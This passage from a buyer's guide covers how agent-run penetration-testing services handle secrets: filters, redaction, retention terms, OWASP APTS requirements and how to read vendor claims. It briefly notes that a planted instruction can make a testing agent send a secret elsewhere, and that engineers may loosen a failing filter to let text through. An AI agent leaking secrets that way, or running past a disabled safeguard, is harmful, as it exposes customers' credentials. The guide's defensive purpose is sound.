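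| 5. How does the agent read a downloaded file? | "We scan downloads for viruses." | "The file stays in quarantine, and a parser returns selected fields." | Model requests from a test with a ZIP export |
| 6. Where does the filter run, and what happens if it fails? | "In our secure cloud." | "On your machines, just before each request leaves. If the filter stops, the run stops." | A demonstration in which someone stops the filter during a run |
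| 7. Who can turn a reference back into the secret? | "Authorised users." | "A program checks the tool, host and position. Two named roles can look up a value, and we log each lookup." | The rules, the list of roles and the log of a refused attempt |
| 8. What do you store, and who can open it? | "Encrypted transcripts." | "Cleaned transcripts for 30 days. Full evidence for seven days, in separate storage with its own access log." | The complete evidence package from a trial run |
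| 9. Which model providers receive data, and how long does each keep it? | "Our provider doesn't train on your data." | "These two providers, through these products, for these periods, including safety logs and uploaded files." | The terms and account settings for each product |
| 10. If a secret leaks, when do you tell us, and who revokes it? | "We follow our incident process." | "We notify you within 24 hours of the first sign. We end the sessions we opened, and you replace the rest." | The record of a practice incident |

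Few suppliers will have a strong answer to all ten questions. "We don't inspect images, so we switch them off for your test" is a good answer to question 4, because the buyer knows how it is protected and what the test will miss.

### Recordings that the supplier has cleaned

The most useful evidence for questions 1 to 5 is a recording of exactly what the harness sent, because it shows whether a token reached the model. A diagram of the system shows only how the supplier intends it to work, and a settings page shows only which protections are on.

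If a supplier removes secrets from a recording before sharing it, as would be sensible in most other situations, the buyer loses the evidence of whether the model saw them. When the buyer finds `[REDACTED]` where an access token should be, it can't tell whether the harness removed the token before the model read it or an employee removed it afterwards. The supplier can avoid this by recording a run on a test copy with a disposable account and planted secrets, so that nobody has a reason to redact the file.

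The buyer should also choose the pages used in the demonstration. A supplier will naturally pick a login form its parser already handles, and a recording with no visible secrets is then little evidence that the system would redact a field called `refreshToken` in an in-house application.

### What a detection rate counts

A supplier may answer question 2 with a figure such as "we detect 99% of secrets". The buyer needs to know whether that means 99% of distinct secrets or 99% of the places where secrets appeared.

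Suppose a run involves five secrets that the harness wasn't given in advance. The access token appears 400 times, because the application repeats it in many responses, and the other four appear once each. A filter that detects only the access token removes 400 of 404 appearances, or 99.0%. But it catches only one of the five secrets, or 20%, and the other four reach the model.

The share of distinct secrets is the more useful figure, preferably broken down by type. The buyer should also ask who chose the samples and whether any came from an application the supplier hadn't examined before.

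### When the filter fails

When a filter breaks, it fails open if unfiltered text still goes through and fails closed if the harness holds the text back. Suppose the agent downloads a log bundle so large that the filter times out. A system that fails open sends the bundle to the model with all its session cookies. One that fails closed returns a message such as "file withheld, filter timed out".

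A system may respond differently to different faults, so a general assurance that it "fails safely" isn't enough. The buyer should ask separately about a crash, a timeout, an unknown file type, text above the size limit and an image that the OCR software can't read. Varlock's and Docker's proxies, for example, handle compressed responses very differently.

A filter that fails closed can hold up a test, and engineers under pressure to finish a run may set it to let text through instead. The buyer should ask who can change that setting, whether the change appears in the final report, and how many items the filter withheld in a typical run. If the supplier answers "none" to the last question, the filter may be excellent or it may fail open.

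The filter's location determines who else handles the unfiltered text. If it runs in the supplier's cloud, the supplier receives every secret the agent encounters, even if the model provider receives none. Some buyers will accept this because they already trust the supplier to attack their application, but the supplier should state it plainly.

### People who can restore a secret

Both people and software can restore secrets, but answers to questions about references tend to be about software, such as which hosts may receive `ACCESS_TOKEN_01`. A support engineer investigating a failed run may be able to open the table of values, and an administrator may be able to turn redaction off for everyone.

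hinotoi-agent (2026), in *Evidence boundaries and redaction defaults*, describes a sensible default in RAPTOR, a security-testing tool. RAPTOR now redacts common secrets from the request history of its web scanner, and sensitive values stay hidden unless an operator deliberately asks for them. For a tool with such an option, the buyer should ask whether the supplier has ever turned redaction off for a customer's run, who approved it and what record remains.

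A buyer can ask the supplier for a useful demonstration in which the agent tries to send a reference to a host the rules don't allow, then check that the harness blocked the request and logged the attempt. A successful login shows only that restoring a secret works.

### Evidence packages and logs that nobody can edit

The usual answer to question 8 is encryption, which protects a transcript from someone who steals the disk. It doesn't stop a colleague from opening the transcript through the supplier's website, or protect a finding that someone pastes into a ticket.

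Secrets often leak through tickets and chat messages. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret-detection software, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that 28% of secret-leak incidents begin entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira. These incidents were 13% more likely to count as critical than leaks in code. The figures cover leaks in general, not agent-run tests, but testing reports end up in the same tools. The buyer should ask for the whole evidence package from a trial run, including the tickets the system creates, and search all of it for secrets.

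Deletion is harder if the supplier also promises a log that nobody can alter. Such a log can use a hash chain, in which the software calculates a short fingerprint of each entry from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint. If someone changes entry 212, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. This helps a buyer who wants to know what the agent did to its application. But if entry 212 contains a database password, the supplier can't remove the password without breaking the chain.

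A supplier can offer both an unalterable log and prompt deletion by writing only references to the log and storing the values somewhere else, where it can delete them. A supplier that promises both should be able to explain which of the two places would hold the database password.

### What "no training" and "zero retention" promise

"No training" means the provider promises not to use the customer's prompts to improve its models, so a later model should not learn an access token from them. The promise does not limit which employees can read the prompts or how long the provider stores them, which could be years.

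"Zero retention" is a promise about storage. Broadly, the provider processes the request, returns the answer and keeps no copy of either. The model still reads the secret, and a planted instruction can still make the agent send it elsewhere. The details also matter more than the name suggests:

- The promise may apply only to certain products or accounts. A supplier's main account could have it while the account behind its new summarising tool does not.
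- Some features can't work without storage. A file that the harness uploads once and refers to later has to stay somewhere in the meantime, and so does a conversation that the provider's software resumes.
- Terms may contain exceptions for suspected misuse or legal obligations. An agent that attacks login pages all day produces text that an automated misuse check could easily flag.
- The promise binds the model provider. It doesn't cover the testing supplier's own transcripts, or another company that relays the requests.

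The harm from a stored copy depends on both the storage period and the life of the secret. A thief who opens the copy can use the secret only while the copy exists and the secret still works, so the period of risk is the shorter of the two. This table uses invented periods and assumes that nobody revokes anything:

| Secret | Works for | Provider keeps prompts for 30 days | Provider keeps nothing, supplier keeps transcripts for 365 days |
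|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Refresh token | 60 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Webhook signing secret | Until someone replaces it | 30 days | 365 days |

In this example, zero retention at the provider helps the buyer less than a shorter retention period at the supplier would. But a thief who copied the signing secret on the last day of that period could still use it afterwards.

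Retention terms differ between a provider's consumer products, its business products and the versions that cloud companies resell, and providers revise these terms. The buyer should therefore ask for the dated terms of the exact product, and for proof that the relevant setting is active on the supplier's account. A link to the provider's general privacy page isn't enough. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises companies that buy agent-run penetration tests to vet every outside model the supplier uses and to have the contract state clearly how the supplier uses their data.

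The alliance also recommends checking for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two common forms of outside assurance about how a company manages security. They are worth having, but an auditor can approve a company's staff training, access reviews and backups without checking any of the requests sent to the model.

### Notice and revocation

A supplier can end the sessions its agents opened, but it usually can't replace the customer's database password or webhook signing secret. Only the customer can stop the misuse of those, and the customer can't start until the supplier has told them about the leak.

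A promise of "notice within 24 hours" depends on when the clock starts. If it starts when the supplier confirms the incident, a two-week investigation can come first. A better contract starts the clock at the first sign that a secret reached somewhere it shouldn't be. The notice should give the time of first exposure and list who may hold copies. Some of these early notices will be false alarms, and the customer will have replaced a key unnecessarily, but that usually does less harm than waiting.

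Before the first run, the buyer should also know who can replace each of the seven secrets, how long that takes and what will stop working in the meantime. Owners often leave a leaked secret in place for years. Digital Applied (2026), in a guide to handling secrets, cites GitGuardian's finding that 64% of the valid credentials that leaked in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Those credentials leaked in many different ways, so the figure doesn't predict what happens after an agent-run test.

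For evidence, the buyer can ask the supplier to run a practice incident, treating a planted secret as real, sending the notice and recording each step. The buyer can then compare the time of the notice with the time of the first model request that contained the secret.

### OWASP's Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard

Buyers can take some of their requirements from the Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard (APTS), published by OWASP, the nonprofit behind the AI Exchange guide. The standard is for systems that carry out penetration tests with little human direction, including commercial products, services and systems that companies build for themselves. It has 173 requirements in eight areas, including staying within the agreed targets and stopping a test immediately.

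The requirements fall into three cumulative tiers. Tier 1 has 72 requirements, Tier 2 adds 85, and Tier 3 adds the last 16, for critical infrastructure and fully autonomous operation. In OWASP's machine-readable list, these six bear most directly on the ten questions, and all six are mandatory within their tier:

| Requirement | Title | Tier | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-023 | Credential and Secret Lifecycle Governance | 2 | 2, 10 |
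| AR-014 | Screenshot and Packet Capture Evidence Standards | 2 | 4, 8 |
| AR-015 | Evidence Classification and Sensitive Data Handling | 1 | 8 |
| AR-017 | Safety Control Regression Testing After Platform Updates | 2 | 6 |
| AR-020 | Audit Trail Isolation from the Agent Runtime | 2 | 8 |
| SC-020 | Action Allowlist Enforcement External to the Model | 1 | 7 |

SE-023, the main requirement on secrets, is in Tier 2, so a supplier can truthfully claim Tier 1 conformance without meeting it.

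SE-023 covers credentials and secrets that a system uses, encounters or generates during testing, according to Hinotoi-agent's *docs* (2026), a contribution that the project accepted on 26 May. These three categories correspond closely to provided, discovered and issued secrets, so a supplier that answers only about the password in its vault has covered one of the three.

The contribution added a template for recording the life of each credential. Its fields include where the credential came from, what it may do, who can access it, what protects it, when someone replaced, revoked or destroyed it, and any exceptions. The template is optional, but a buyer can ask for a completed copy from a trial run. For the invoicing test, that copy should have at least seven entries. If it has two, the supplier has probably recorded only what the customer handed over.

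A second template, from Hinotoi-agent's *docs* (2026), accepted on 15 May, covers question 9. It records how long the supplier keeps data, how the supplier deletes data and verifies the deletion, and how it handles customers' deletion requests. The template supports several requirements in the standard's supply-chain area, including TP-015 and TP-021. That area covers trust in AI providers, data handling, keeping customers' data separate and disclosing the underlying model.

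A matching title doesn't prove that a requirement addresses secrets. For example, "Error Message Neutrality" (MR-003) belongs to the area on manipulation, which deals with threats such as prompt injection, although its title seems to answer question 3. If a supplier cites it, the buyer should ask for the passage that covers a password in an error page. The buyer should check the text of every other requirement in the table above in the same way, because the detailed text and verification procedure determine what the supplier has to show.

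OWASP does not certify anyone or require an outside audit, and a self-assessment is as valid under the standard as an independent one. Astra Security, which sells penetration tests and supported the standard's development, warns buyers that a conformance claim without evidence is "indistinguishable from marketing claims". It recommends asking suppliers to tie each answer to a requirement number. Astra benefits if buyers adopt a standard it helped to shape, but its advice is sound.

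OWASP's reading guide starts buyers with a Vendor Evaluation Guide, followed by an Evidence Request Checklist. Reviewers also get procedures for Customer Acceptance Testing. A contract can cite an exact requirement by its identifier, such as `APTS-v0.1.0-SE-023`.

OWASP's project page still listed 0.1.0 as the latest version on 21 November 2026, but Astra Security announces on a product page that "Version 1.0 is live". A supplier that claims conformance with version 1.0 should therefore provide the document it used. Even 0.1.0 doesn't identify a single text. One copy of OWASP's introduction with that number gives a total of ten optional practices and another gives thirteen, and contributors added both templates without changing the version number. A contract should give the text's date as well as its version number.

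### What four suppliers and projects have published

The ten questions also help with reading public statements, which usually answer one or two of them.

Ridge Security addresses question 2 directly, saying that a password, session token or customer record discovered by an agent does not have to go to the model. This is a broader promise than most, and the company has a commercial reason to make it, since it sells the platform. The claim means that a system can be designed to work without sending the secret, but it does not show how often secrets get through. Ridge Security calls this a problem of architecture rather than simply of filtering, but the design still depends on detection, so the buyer needs the recall figures.

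In its guidance, AWS tells customers to give its testing agent, AWS Security Agent, the application's addresses and login details, with the credentials kept in its credential store, AWS Secrets Manager. This shows where the provided password is stored. AWS also explains that the agent adapts its attack plan to the responses it receives, so the next question is what form those responses are in when they reach the model, and whether they include a login response.

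An earlier version of the project page for *pentest-ai*, a testing tool that runs on the user's own computer, has the slogan "No cloud. No telemetry. Your laptop, your keys, your data." In the sample run, the tool takes the password from a secrets manager, logs in and reports "Session captured". Ordinary software seems to hold the session, which is a good sign for question 1. But "No cloud" could mean that no data leaves the laptop, or only that the tool's makers run no servers of their own. "Your keys" might include the user's key for a remote model provider. A buyer can settle this by asking which model the tool calls and whose machine that model runs on.

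RAPTOR redacts stored request history, so this is mainly relevant to question 8. Redaction can keep secrets from people who read the history later, but the model may have read the original response before the tool saved it. The buyer should compare the saved history with the recorded model requests from the same run.

All of these statements are true and common, but they differ in which secrets and which readers they cover, so it would be a mistake to rank the suppliers by how reassuring their statements sound.

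### Reading one answer sentence by sentence

Suppose a supplier replies to the ten questions with a single paragraph:

> Your credentials never reach the AI. They stay encrypted in our vault, and our agents use them through a secure proxy. We automatically redact sensitive data from prompts. Our model provider does not train on your data and offers zero data retention. Only authorised staff can access test evidence. Our platform conforms to the OWASP APTS standard. We will notify you promptly of any confirmed incident.

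A supplier may say, "Your credentials never reach the AI." The word "your" probably limits this claim to credentials the customer supplied. An access token would ordinarily count as the customer's credential too, but a supplier could argue that the application issued it. "Never" is a strong word for a system that shows web pages to a model, because even the supplied password can come back in an error message. The buyer should ask to see the model request that followed a login.

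The answer "They stay encrypted in our vault, and our agents use them through a secure proxy" describes a sound design for the outgoing request, although the password can't stay encrypted throughout because the proxy has to send the real value to the application. The answer doesn't cover what the application sends back, so the follow-up question is whether the proxy inspects responses and what it does with those it can't read.

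A supplier may say, "We automatically redact sensitive data from prompts." Engineers sometimes use "prompts" for everything the model receives and sometimes only for the instructions a person writes. If the supplier means only the instructions, tool results, screenshots and files reach the model unfiltered. The supplier should list the inputs that the filter covers, give its recall by type and explain what happens when it times out.

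A supplier may answer, "Our model provider does not train on your data and offers zero data retention." The provider may offer zero retention, but the supplier may not have bought it or switched it on. The answer also covers only one provider, although a second model may summarise files or check findings. The buyer should ask for the name of every provider, the product used and the active setting. The answer also leaves out how long the supplier itself stores data.

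A supplier may answer that "only authorised staff can access test evidence", but this is true of any system with a login, since the supplier decides whom to authorise. A useful answer would give the number of people and their roles, say whether they include contractors, and explain how the supplier would notice if one of them downloaded everything. It would also cover copies in bug trackers, where the supplier's access rules don't apply.

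A supplier may answer, "Our platform conforms to the OWASP APTS standard," without giving a tier, version, date or assessor. If the supplier means Tier 1, the claim doesn't cover SE-023. The buyer can ask who carried out the assessment and request the completed credential record from one run.

If a supplier answers, "We will notify you promptly of any confirmed incident," the words "promptly" and "confirmed" leave the timing up to the supplier. It might also decide that a token in a model prompt isn't an incident, because the model provider is a contracted business partner. Your contract with the supplier should define an incident as any secret reaching a model, transcript or person not on an agreed list, and set a notification deadline in hours, counted from the first sign of the incident.

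The supplier may have good controls behind all these sentences, because sales staff often write such replies without consulting the engineers. To find out, the buyer can ask for a test run on a disposable copy of the invoicing application that includes a login, a forced error, a new API key on the screen and a configuration export. The buyer can then ask to see the unedited model requests from that run. A supplier that records its model requests can deliver this within days. If it can't produce the recording, it can't know whether its first sentence is true.
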